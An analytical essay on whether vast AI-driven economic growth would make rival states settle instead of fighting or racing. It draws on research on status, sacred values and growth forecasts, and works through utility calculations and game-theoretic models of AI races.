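The political scientist Jonathan Renshon defines a state's status as its rank among the states it sees as competitors. In the *Introduction* (2017) to his book *Fighting for Status*, he argues that leaders want status because it feels good and because other states defer to those that have it. The second reason overlaps with the realist view that states seek power to be safe. But status depends on what others believe, so a state cannot get it simply by becoming richer.

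Conflict becomes more likely when a state thinks it deserves a higher rank than others give it, often because its economy or army has grown. To rise, it must change the minds of many governments. Renshon thinks governments revise their views of rank only after events that are public, dramatic and hard to misread, and wars often meet that description.

Renshon (2016) tested this in *Status Deficits and War* using data on states since the early nineteenth century. He estimated each state's status from its diplomatic ties, giving more weight to ties with high-status states. He then compared that status with the rank the state's material capabilities would suggest. He also grouped states with their peers, since Mongolia does not compete for rank with Britain. States with larger status deficits were significantly more likely to start wars and lesser military disputes, and deficits relative to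 peers mattered most. Starting a conflict also seemed to raise a state's status over the next five and ten years.

The last finding is in doubt because Ward (2020), in *Status from fighting?*, argued that Renshon had not properly separated the effect of fighting from that of material power. When Ward corrected for this, starting a dispute no longer raised a state's diplomatic rank, and winning one raised it less than Renshon had found. Leaders may still fight for status in the mistaken belief that fighting raises it.

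Status is also hard to separate from fear. Fearon gives fear as a reason for Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, but in Levy, Barnhart and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23* (2019), a discussion of Renshon's book, Barry O'Neill says its appeal for Vladimir Putin is probably prestige. He says the torpedo doesn't change the strategic situation, because neither country can defend itself against the other's missiles anyway.

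Some scholars give status far more weight. Richard Ned Lebow, in *The Past and Future of War*, calls the quest for status the main source of war, ahead of security and wealth. By one of his counts, status was the dominant motive in 58 per cent of wars and security in 18 per cent. Renshon says that even people sympathetic to the general argument might be sceptical of such figures.

Germany before the First World War is a common example, but it supports both sides. Germany threatened war over Morocco in 1905 and 1911, although it did not want to acquire the country. Joslyn Barnhart, another contributor to the roundtable, thinks it wanted Britain and France to treat it as a world power. But Jack Levy points out that in 1911 and 1912 Germany gave up its costly naval race with Britain and moved resources back to the army. There was a limit to what it would spend on status. If other states have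 similar limits, the risk of losing a vast economic expansion should restrain them too.

### Sacred values

People who hold something sacred may refuse to weigh gains and losses at all. If they see an offer of money as an attempt to buy their principles, a larger offer can make them angrier.

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues tested this in surveys of Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. A random third of each group judged a peace deal that required a painful compromise. Another third judged the same deal with an added material benefit, and the rest judged the original deal with an added symbolic concession from the other side. Each group considered two deals, and the table shows one deal per group.

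| Group | Compromise | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 601 settlers | Israel gives up 99 per cent of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| 535 refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up the claim to the West Bank that it holds sacred |
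| 719 students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally renounces its sacred claim to the West Bank |

Nearly all the participants disliked these compromises, but only some held the issue sacred, meaning that they would not trade it for any benefit to their people. This group included 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and about 80 per cent of the refugees. Offers of material benefits made them angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. Participants who strongly opposed compromise but did not hold the issue sacred became less hostile when the deal improved.

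Symbolic concessions softened opposition among those who held the issue sacred. The odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust fell by about half, as did the odds that a refugee would feel joy at news of a suicide attack. Among settlers, the odds of intense support for violence fell to about a quarter. The concessions did not seem to make participants more confident that the deal would succeed, so higher hopes of peace probably do not explain the effect.

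The material benefit in the second deals for settlers and refugees was a life of peace and prosperity, free from the other side's violence, and it also backfired. That benefit is close to what Drexler would offer, though on a far smaller scale. The deals were hypothetical, and earlier laboratory work had led some psychologists to call such values "pseudosacred", because people gave them up when offered enough in return. A thousandfold increase in wealth might be enough. But Ginges and colleagues had predicted that stronger incentives would cause more outrage, and the people they studied had far more at stake in the dispute than the American students in most of the earlier experiments.

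A value can become sacred without having religious origins. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes Atran as saying that material offers also backfired over Iran's right to nuclear capability. Leadership in AI could become sacred to a country in the same way. The American government does not seem to treat it as sacred yet, since it has been willing to trade some of its lead in chips for revenue.

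### How rivals could settle such disputes

Drexler replies that unequal rank is compatible with high living standards for everyone. High living standards make losing less painful, but somebody still has to come second. States can sometimes avoid deciding who ranks first. At the Potsdam conference in 1945, Truman, Churchill and Stalin could not agree on who should enter the room first, so they came in at the same time through three separate doors.

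People can also hold rank in many separate hierarchies. A badly paid violinist may be the best in town, and a small country such as Norway can seek standing through humanitarian work. Some status comes from belonging to a group, such as the great powers. Members can admit a newcomer without giving up their own places, although membership means less as the group grows. Hans Morgenthau, a founder of modern realism, suggested offering rivals "status bribes" of this kind.

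Adding hierarchies does not always reduce conflict. Levy and a co-author found that Japan fought China in 1894 mainly to win recognition from the European powers, using a war in the East Asian hierarchy to enter theirs. Separate hierarchies would also help only if the United States and China valued different things, and at present both want to lead in AI.

A symbolic settlement may work in disputes over sacred values where payment fails. In interviews in 2006, Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said his side could talk about negotiating the right of return if Israel apologised for what happened to Palestinians in 1948. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt Hamas had recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod, who also interviewed leaders in the conflict, suggest several ways to overcome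 the barriers that sacred values create. But Hamad and Ben Israel each wanted the other side to move first, and a leader who apologises can lose support at home.

None of these replies deals with people who want power over others, a problem Drexler concedes in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. One person can have this power only if someone else obeys. Abundance may even make obedience harder to buy, since rich people have less reason to take orders for wages. Anyone who still wanted to rule people, and not just machines, might have to use force.

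### Taiwan and other present disputes

Most disputes involve both goods that growth can supply and goods it cannot. In the South China Sea, Drexler's example, abundance would make the fish and gas less worth fighting over, but the rival governments would still disagree about sovereignty and whose navy should dominate. The Falkland Islands had so little material value to Britain that officials in 1952 discussed giving them up to save money. They advised keeping the islands because Britain would otherwise lose prestige, and Britain fought Argentina over them thirty years later.

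Territory is a particular problem if neither side will accept only part of it. Fearon considered this as a possible cause of war but doubted that it explains many cases, because the side that gets the land can usually compensate the other with money or concessions elsewhere. The experiments with settlers and refugees suggest that compensation can fail when people hold the land sacred, because they may take the offer as an insult.

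Taiwan involves nearly all of these motives. Its chip industry is a material prize, which would matter less if AI helped other countries build advanced factories. But China's leaders describe unification as part of the nation's "rejuvenation", and a 2005 Chinese law provides for the use of force if Taiwan secedes. Unification sounds like a sacred value, although we cannot tell from official language whether leaders would refuse every trade. Losing Taiwan could also lower America's status, because allies might see it as a sign of decline. China and the United States also have military reasons to care who controls the island.

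For most of Taiwan's 23 million people, the issue is who governs them. In 2018 China offered Taiwanese companies and workers easier access to its economy, but support for unification in Taiwan has remained low. Greater wealth would not remove their objection to rule by the Chinese Communist Party.

A symbolic formula has helped contain the dispute for half a century. In a joint statement with China in 1972, the United States acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait maintained there was one China, but did not say it agreed. The wording let both governments put off the question of who should rule the island, and military deterrence gave them another reason to wait. Abundance would give both more to lose in a war. But if China's leaders came to believe that an American lead in AI would soon put unification permanently out of reach, they might decide not to wait.

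## Whether a far larger total makes a fair share more attractive

Drexler's argument should be strongest when two governments care only about their own resources, not about rank or safety. Even then, whether they would settle for half depends on how much growth they can expect, what happens to a government that tries for more and fails, and how they value wealth far beyond anything they have had.

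### How soon a thousandfold increase could come

The economy would take about 200 years to grow a thousandfold at the usual 3.5 per cent a year, 26 years at 30 per cent, and ten years at 100 per cent. Forecasters disagree about which rate to expect. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes forecasts in which AI adds from 0.1 to 30 per cent to annual growth over the next decade.

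Most economists expect growth near the low end. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 forecasters with excellent records and several hundred members of the public. The median forecast for US growth up to 2030 was about 2.5 per cent a year. If AI were to surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 per cent in the late 2040s, and the median AI professional expected 5.3 per cent.

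AI has advanced quickly since the survey closed in February 2026, but that alone might not change these answers much. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's article about the survey, gives some of the economists' reasons: no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth before, and power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build.

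Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. They still call growth above 10 per cent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4 or 5 per cent is more reasonable. In their view, explosive growth requires AI to automate work quickly across the whole economy and to speed up research. People must also keep spending heavily on the goods that AI makes cheap, firms must find buyers for the extra output, and cyberattacks must not destroy much of it. They have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033.

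The economist Charles Jones describes the tasks that AI cannot yet do as weak links in a chain. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, he writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Growth therefore speeds up greatly only once machines can do nearly all the tasks. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) develops the same idea using the history of American automation. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13 per cent growth by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner.

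People who work on AI tend to expect faster growth than economists do. Moll and Imas cite Amodei, who has suggested 10 to 15 per cent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in an essay that growth could reach 30 per cent or more within a decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to expect the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100 per cent a year.

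Some economic models produce growth that fast. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops. Advances in one field of research help other fields, and higher output funds more research. Growth keeps accelerating if these loops outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In one simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. No real economy could do that, but the result shows that the loops outweigh the difficulty of finding new ideas under the model's assumptions. Bottlenecks don't prevent accelerating growth in the model if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

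Anton Korinek, who worked on that paper, also worked on one that projects much slower growth. In the most extreme scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), growth reaches 15 per cent a year by 2030. Automating research adds little to growth there, because physical tasks still hold research back. The paper leaves out rapid progress in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation, so it probably understates how much automating research could add. Its scenarios are not predictions, and it gives them no probabilities.

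| Annual growth | Who expects or describes it | Size of the economy after 15 years | Years to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Median forecast to 2030 in Karger and colleagues | 1.4 times today's | 280 |
| 5.3% | AI professionals in the same survey, if AI advances rapidly | 2.2 times | 134 |
| 15% | Extreme scenario in Korinek and colleagues | 8 times | 49 |
| 30% | Aschenbrenner | 51 times | 26 |
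| 100% | Douglas, as Moll and Imas read him | 33,000 times | 10 |

If each rate held for the whole period, as assumed in the table, only the last two would produce a thousandfold increase within the working life of someone now entering government.

### How sure of winning a party must be

Drexler's argument can work with less than a thousandfold increase. If A has logarithmic utility and a failed grab for 90 per cent leaves it with what it owns today, the grab needs a 41 per cent chance of success to be worth attempting when the total grows by half. The required chance rises to 80 per cent for tenfold growth, 89 per cent for a hundredfold and 92 per cent for a thousandfold, so most of the rise comes by tenfold growth.

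MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of technological progress in a decade would probably fall between the last two. A century of growth at 3.5 per cent multiplies output by about 31. If all of that growth came in a decade, A would need an 85 per cent chance. Fifteen years of growth at 5.3 per cent would raise the required chance only to 57 per cent. If the experts in the survey are right, even very capable AI would give a confident government little reason to hold back.

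The answer also depends on how A values resources, so the next table adds two alternatives to logarithmic utility. With linear utility, every unit is worth the same, so A cares only about the average outcome. With a relative risk aversion of 2, extra resources lose value faster than under logarithmic utility, and each doubling is worth half as much as the one before.

| How A values resources | Failure leaves today's holdings, 50% growth | Failure leaves today's holdings, thousandfold growth | Failure leaves a tenth of the new total, any growth |
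|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 29% | 56% | 50% |
| Logarithmic | 41% | 92% | 73% |
| Relative risk aversion of 2 | 53% | 99.96% | 90% |

The last column has a single figure for each row because all three ways of valuing resources have constant relative risk aversion, so only proportions matter. If the total is 1.5 units, A chooses between a certain 0.75 and a gamble that yields either 1.35 or 0.15. If the total is 1,000, the amounts are 500, 900 and 100. In both cases, an equal share is five times what a loser gets and a winner gets 1.8 times an equal share, so A makes the same choice.

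In the middle columns, growth matters only because the loser gets none of it. The half unit A has today is a third of a total of 1.5, but only a two-thousandth of a total of 1,000. If A would instead keep even 1 per cent of the new total after a failed grab, then under logarithmic utility it would need an 87 per cent chance of success for the grab to be worth attempting, however large the total becomes.

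Fighting can also reduce what the winner gets. If a contest destroys 30 per cent of the total, A ends up with 63 per cent of the original amount if it wins and 7 per cent if it loses. With logarithmic utility, the chance of winning that A needs to justify fighting rises from 73 to 89 per cent. If the contest destroys more than four-ninths of the total, A would get less by winning nine-tenths of the remainder than by sharing, so it should refuse to fight even if it is certain to win. This holds whether the total has grown by 50 per cent or a thousandfold.

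The economic argument is therefore strongest if losing would mean a ruinous war or AI escaping human control. A country that merely came second might still grow rich by buying AI services from the winner. In that case the last column applies, and abundance gives the country no extra reason to hold back.

Drexler's doubts about the logarithm suggest another reason the size of the total could matter. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he argues that people judge future wealth from where they stand today. If so, someone who now has half a unit may see little difference between 100 units and 500. Constant relative risk aversion rules this out because it treats a fivefold difference the same at every level of wealth.

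A formula in which value levels off as wants are met can represent Drexler's point. Suppose the value of Q units is 1 − e^(−Q/100), which reaches 63 per cent of its maximum at 100 units and over 99 per cent at 500. If a loser keeps a tenth of the new total, A needs only a 50 per cent chance of success when the total grows by half, but a 98 per cent chance when it grows a thousandfold. After thousandfold growth, a loser would be quite comfortable, but a winner would gain almost nothing over an equal share.

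This version of the argument holds even if a failed attempt to seize more would destroy nothing. But it depends on leaders continuing to value wealth as they do today, and a government that had already become a hundred times richer might have found uses for the money.

### A larger prize can draw more effort

All these calculations assume that A gets half if it doesn't try for more. In another kind of model, a side that doesn't compete gets nothing. *Economics of Conflict*, an overview of economic models of fighting, describes two identical, risk-neutral rivals who want the same resource, with no authority to enforce either one's claim. Each chooses how much to spend on arms. In the simplest version, a side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so a side that spends twice as much as its rival has a two-thirds chance of winning. The winner takes the whole prize, and both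 sides lose what they spent.

If A spends a on arms, B spends b and the prize is R, A's expected payoff is aR/(a + b) − a. An extra unit of arms raises A's chance of winning by b/(a + b)². A keeps buying arms until that increase, multiplied by R, equals 1, and B does the same. When they spend equally, the increase is 1/(4a), so each spends R/4. Together they spend half the prize, and each has an expected payoff of a quarter of it.

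In this model, a larger prize leads to a bigger arms race. If the prize grows from 1.5 units to 1,000, each side's spending on arms rises from 0.375 to 250. Both sides still prefer the larger prize, because their expected gain after subtracting that spending also rises from 0.375 to 250. Each would gain twice as much if they split the prize equally without arming, but if B had no arms, A could take everything with a very small force.

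This effect persists even when the rivals are risk-averse. Suppose both have logarithmic utility and each can spend only from the half unit it owns today. The winner takes all the growth, and the loser keeps whatever it hasn't spent. Each side then spends about 22 per cent of its present resources if the total will grow by half, and about 82 per cent if it will grow a thousandfold. Both dislike the risk of ending up with so little, but the thousandfold growth is valuable enough that neither is willing to leave it to the other.

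The result is different if racing uses up the resources that would produce the growth. *Economics of Conflict* describes a version in which the prize is whatever the two sides produce, and resources used for arms can't be used for production. If the sides are equally productive and the chance of winning is determined as before, each devotes half its resources to arms. A thousandfold rise in productivity doesn't change that share, because it multiplies both the prize and the output given up for each unit of arms. Abundance therefore intensifies the contest mainly when spending today can capture much larger gains later, as investors in AI hope it will.

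Laboratory experiments support the prediction that larger prizes draw more effort. In a typical experiment, people receive some money and can spend part of it to improve their chance of winning a prize. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) reviews studies in which total effort rose with the size of the prize. Across 30 experiments, average effort was also 72 per cent higher than the theory predicts. If two rivals in the simple model overspent by that much, their combined spending would equal 86 per cent of the prize's value.

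Some people seem to value winning itself. In one of Sheremeta's experiments, some participants spent money to win a contest that had no prize, and the same people spent more when there was one. Impulsiveness may be another cause, though government committees might restrain it. The prizes in these experiments were tiny compared with a thousandfold increase in wealth, so the results are weak evidence of how much effort nations would devote to gaining one.

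Other findings in the review are more favorable to Drexler. People spend less when luck has more influence on who wins. Drexler argues that nobody can be sure how extra effort in an AI race will affect who wins, and if governments agreed, they might race less hard. Weaker players also tend to try less hard against much stronger opponents, which reduces total spending, but this works only if the weaker side can accept losing.

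### Whose values count

Economists have tried to estimate relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies based on how people spread their spending over time. They found that published estimates tend to be too high because journals and researchers favour some results over others. After correcting for this, they put the average at 1 in economics, which matches logarithmic utility, and between 2 and 7 in finance.

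The difference matters a great deal for Drexler's argument. At a risk aversion of 7, a party that would keep today's holdings after a failed grab would need a 91 per cent chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile, even if the total were to grow by only half. If failure left it with a tenth of the new total, it would need near certainty. People that cautious would rarely gamble for a larger share anyway, so abundance would make little difference. At 1, the size of the growth and the cost of failure both matter. But the studies measured ordinary changes in spending, and nobody has observed how people choose between becoming two hundred times richer and a thousand times richer.

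People also tend to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, by Brown, Imai and colleagues, examined 607 estimates of this effect from 150 articles. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) gives their unadjusted average as 1.97 and their median as 1.69. An average of 1.97 means a loss counts about twice as much as an equal gain.

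Whether a government sees an outcome as a loss depends on what it expects. If it already thinks of half the new total as its own, it will see a failed grab as a loss. Doubling the weight of that loss raises the required chance of success from 92 to about 96 per cent if the total grows a thousandfold, and from 41 to about 58 per cent if it grows by only half. If the government compares every outcome with today, and even a loser would be two hundred times richer, no outcome feels like a loss and loss aversion has no effect. A government that expects to win the race may see an equal share as the loss. Psychologists have found that people often take more risk to avoid a certain loss, so loss aversion could then make a grab more likely.

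Most of these measurements come from people making choices about their own money, but the leaders who decide on an AI race do not personally consume their country's share. A ruler who is already rich may gain little comfort from a thousandfold increase in national output, though better medicine might still tempt him. He may care more about keeping office, and an equal division could endanger him if his supporters regard it as surrender.

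The calculation changes for a leader who wants power rather than wealth. Suppose he values only his country's share of the world's resources. If a failed grab destroys the growth and returns both sides to the equal holdings they have today, he still has half, which is what a fair deal would have given him. Any chance of success then justifies the attempt. Drexler's argument relies mainly on the threat of losing the growth, which might not deter this leader at all. He would hold back only if failure reduced his country's share or removed him from power.

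Some aims can also absorb any amount of resources. A movement that wants to settle as many planets as possible, or to have as many people as possible live by its faith, might value the thousandth planet or follower as much as the first. Its utility would then be linear. If failure would leave it with today's holdings, the required chance of success never rises above 56 per cent, however large the total becomes.

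Even a weak aim of this kind could make a grab more tempting as wealth grows. Suppose a government has logarithmic utility for ordinary purposes, but also places a constant value of 0.01 on every extra unit because it wants to advance some cause without limit. That value makes up only half of one per cent of what an extra unit is worth to the government today. Suppose also that the loser of a grab would keep a tenth of the total. If the total grows by half, the cause has almost no effect, and the government still needs a 73 per cent chance of success to prefer a grab to a fair share. After thousandfold growth, its ordinary wants are so well supplied that the cause dominates its choice, and a 55 per cent chance is enough.

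## Whether large shared gains change the structure of an AI race

In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler uses a payoff matrix to describe the choice facing two great powers in an AI race. Each can try to dominate its rival or work with it toward defensive stability.

| Drexler's matrix | B cooperates | B tries to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| **A tries to dominate** | 100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

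Drexler put in the question marks because he thinks nobody can say how a contest for dominance would end. The small gap between 95 and 100 reflects his view that a winner who took nearly everything would be only slightly better off than with a fair share.

Drexler says that well-informed states would choose to cooperate if they were confident in each other. He thinks they don't cooperate because they believe defensive stability is technically impossible. That belief rules out the top-left cell, and neither state will accept defeat, so an arms race looks like the only realistic option.

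His numbers do not quite support this. Suppose each side is equally likely to win or lose if both try to dominate, so that the contest is worth zero on average. If B cooperates, A gets 95 by cooperating and 100 by trying to dominate. If B tries to dominate, A gets −100 by cooperating and 0 by trying to dominate. Either way, A does better by trying to dominate, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Greater abundance might shrink the 5-point advantage to 1 point, but A would still do better by trying to dominate, however confident it was that B would cooperate.

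### The chance of being caught

The game changes if a bid for dominance can fail. Suppose a cooperating state has a probability d of discovering its rival's bid in time to stop it, in which case both states get 0. A bid against a cooperative rival is then worth 100(1 − d) on average, so A does better to cooperate if d is above 5 per cent. A still does better to compete if it expects B to bid for dominance, so this is now an assurance game. If cooperation were worth only 50, d would have to exceed 50 per cent for cooperation to be the better choice against a cooperative B.

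A also has to trust B. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 95p − 100(1 − d)(1 − p), and a bid for dominance is worth 100(1 − d)p. Cooperating is better if p is above 100(1 − d)/95. When d is 10 per cent, A must be about 95 per cent confident that B will cooperate, and most governments could not be that confident about a rival. When d is 50 per cent, A needs to be only about 53 per cent confident.

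The next table replaces Drexler's figure of 95 with the value of an equal share under logarithmic utility, scaled so that a nine-tenths share is worth 100.

| Growth in the total | Value of an equal share | Chance of detection needed for an assurance game | Confidence needed in the rival if d is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 41 | 59% | No level is enough |
| Tenfold | 80 | 20% | 63% |
| Hundredfold | 89 | 11% | 56% |
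| Thousandfold | 92 | 8% | 54% |

Abundance changes the structure of the game, but most of the change comes with the first tenfold increase. After that, better detection helps much more than further growth. Going from tenfold to thousandfold growth lowers the confidence A needs by nine percentage points. With thousandfold growth expected, raising d from 10 to 50 per cent lowers it by 44 points, from 98 to 54 per cent.

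These figures assume that a state loses the shared gains if its bid fails. If B caught A and then resumed cooperating on the old terms, A would have risked nothing. But B would also lose 95 points by refusing to cooperate, so A might doubt that B would refuse, and larger shared gains would give A more reason to doubt it. A milder penalty may be more believable. If B kept cooperating on terms worth only 50 points to A, a bid would be a mistake whenever d was above 10 per cent.

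Drexler concedes in a note that his figures may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of reclaiming sacred land. If those joys made victory worth 120, d would have to exceed 21 per cent.

### Restraint based on shared danger

States in Drexler's matrix cooperate mainly because they have so much to gain together, whereas in most published models of an AI race they hold back because racing could end in disaster for both. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presented an early model of this kind. In it, greater enmity between the competing teams makes disaster more likely, and knowing more about one another's progress can also raise the risk.

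In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reason for racing to superintelligence is also a reason to avoid it. States would race only if they thought winning would give them a decisive military advantage. But in that case rivals might attack to stop the project, and losing control of the system would threaten the country that built it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government.

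Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same. The required confidence falls as mutual restraint becomes more valuable compared with a mutual race, so they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

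But their payoff for the state left behind seems too high. They assume states regard being at an enemy's mercy as a worst-case outcome, yet in their matrix it is only 1 point worse than a mutual race. If being left behind were worth −10, a state would need 58 per cent confidence in its rival.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from a prisoner's dilemma and changes it in two steps. In the original dilemma, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state and a mutual race is worth 2, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. The first step lowers the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers. This does not remove the dilemma, since a state can still get 4 instead of 3 by racing against a rival that holds back.

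Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's second step is to lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. They argue that a lead in AI may not bring domination, because rivals could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. Racing alone is now worth the same as mutual restraint, so they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers, a state with any doubt about its rival should still race, because it gains a point if the rival races and loses nothing if the rival holds back. They also argue that a state can make its rival less likely to race by holding back itself, an effect the payoffs don't include.

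Drexler's argument could strengthen theirs. They lower the value of winning until it equals the value of restraint. Abundance would also raise the value of restraint, almost to what winning would otherwise be worth, so a state would be strictly better off holding back if its rival did the same.

But restraint based on shared gains may be harder to verify. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project by its enormous data centres, and that a state could show it had no such project without revealing much else. They doubt that states could control AI in general, because its military and civilian uses look alike and it will spread through the whole economy. The abundance Drexler describes requires that spread. States might therefore find it easier to check that nobody is building superintelligence than to check how a rival is using a vast number of AI services.

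### How gains and danger combine

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, includes both gains and danger in one model. The first country to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) gains A and the second gains B. If either country accelerates by neglecting safety, both lose c when AGI arrives. If only one accelerates, the other has a probability x, below one half, of being first.

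The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game, which here has the same structure as an assurance game. The condition depends on the gap between the prizes for first and second place, not on their total, so making both prizes larger is not enough. To help, abundance has to narrow the gap or make a disaster worse.

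With logarithmic utility and a nine-to-one division, this gap stays at 2.20 however much the total grows, but the loss from a disaster that destroyed the growth would increase. Suppose x is 20 per cent, and accelerating brings a risk that both countries end up with only what they have today. If the total would otherwise grow tenfold, mutual restraint is stable when that risk is above 27 per cent. This threshold falls to 14 per cent for hundredfold growth and 9 per cent for thousandfold growth. If the countries valued every unit of resources equally, the threshold for thousandfold growth would be about 32 per cent.

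Here abundance discourages racing by giving countries more to lose. It would have much less effect if the likely disaster were human extinction, because countries would then lose everything even without abundance.

Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that repeatedly choose their pace and earn income from AI before AGI arrives. Suppose accelerating would raise a country's expected payoff by 1 if AGI arrived in the current round. If the chance of arrival is 10 per cent, mutual restraint is stable as long as a country earns at least 0.11 more in each round by holding back than by accelerating alone. The required difference rises to 1 if the chance is 50 per cent, and to 9 if it is 90 per cent. Income from AI services could therefore help restrain a race in its early years, but would do little to stop countries from accelerating at the end, when AGI seemed close.

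Currie's draft paper *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026) finds that if racing raises consumption, the racers will eventually stop once they are rich enough. This supports the idea that wealth can end a race, but the wealth has to arrive before the most dangerous systems do. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) analyzes a series of games between the United States and China in which risks that build up over time, rather than growing wealth, could create the conditions for cooperation.

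### Four strategic worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two states would pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Catastrophe costs both states C. Depending on these values, on how far ahead one state is and on how uncertain the technology is, the states can be in one of four "worlds":

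- In Safe Harmony, both states pause, because the danger outweighs anything they could gain by racing.
- In Trust, the states are in an assurance game.
- In Preemption, both race.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses but the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

Roussel and colleagues find that a stable pause is possible in more cases when the winner's advantage (W) is smaller. Abundance can reduce W. If utility is logarithmic and the loser gets a tenth of the total, W is 0.76 after tenfold growth but only 0.29 after thousandfold growth. The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states, using the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they illustrate.

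| Case | Winner's advantage (W) | C needed for a stable mutual pause | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loser gets nothing | 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser gets a tenth, tenfold growth | 0.76 | 0.97 | 6.5 |
| Loser gets a tenth, hundredfold growth | 0.42 | 0.10 | 3.2 |
| Loser gets a tenth, thousandfold growth | 0.29 | 0 | 1.9 |

If C is 1, a catastrophe would leave a state as far below its present position as a safe win would put it above. If C is zero, the worst a race could do is deprive both states of the growth. After thousandfold growth, a mutual pause is stable even when C is zero, so shared gains can move equal rivals from Preemption to Trust. To reach Safe Harmony, the rivals would have to fear a catastrophe almost twice as bad as a safe win is good.

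Abundance matters even more if one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win nine times in ten if both states made the same choice. If the loser gets nothing, the leader pauses and the laggard races when C is between about 1.0 and 3.7. If the laggard can count on a tenth of a total that has grown a thousandfold, both states pause when C is above about 0.4.

Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety summits that began in 2023 as evidence that governments increasingly see loss of control over AI as damaging. These do show growing concern, but a government can sign a summit declaration without deciding that losing control would be worse than losing the race.

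### When danger does not deter

In some models, shared danger cannot stop a race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses for safety falls behind immediately, while the danger from unsafe AI comes later, so both states race. Abundance does not help either. If the multiple is 1, equal gains in capability make neither state more secure.

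*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2025) models two states about to deploy AGI. The first to deploy loses an amount I. With probability π the system is safe, and the follower gets a share S of the prize V while the leader gets the rest. Otherwise both suffer the same disaster, so its size doesn't affect whether a state prefers to lead or follow. A state deploys first if (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I, even if it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed.

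Sharing the prize does affect this decision, since a state gains nothing by leading if the follower gets half. But the larger the prize, the more equal the division must be to remove the incentive to go first. If π is 50 per cent and deployment costs 10 units, the follower must get at least 40 per cent of a 100-unit prize, or at least 49 per cent of a 1,000-unit prize. The states in the model are risk-neutral, so without a nearly equal division, abundance would make them more eager to deploy first.

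Tan also shows how danger can speed up a race. A state that believes its own AI is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first, and that reason becomes stronger as the possible disaster becomes worse.

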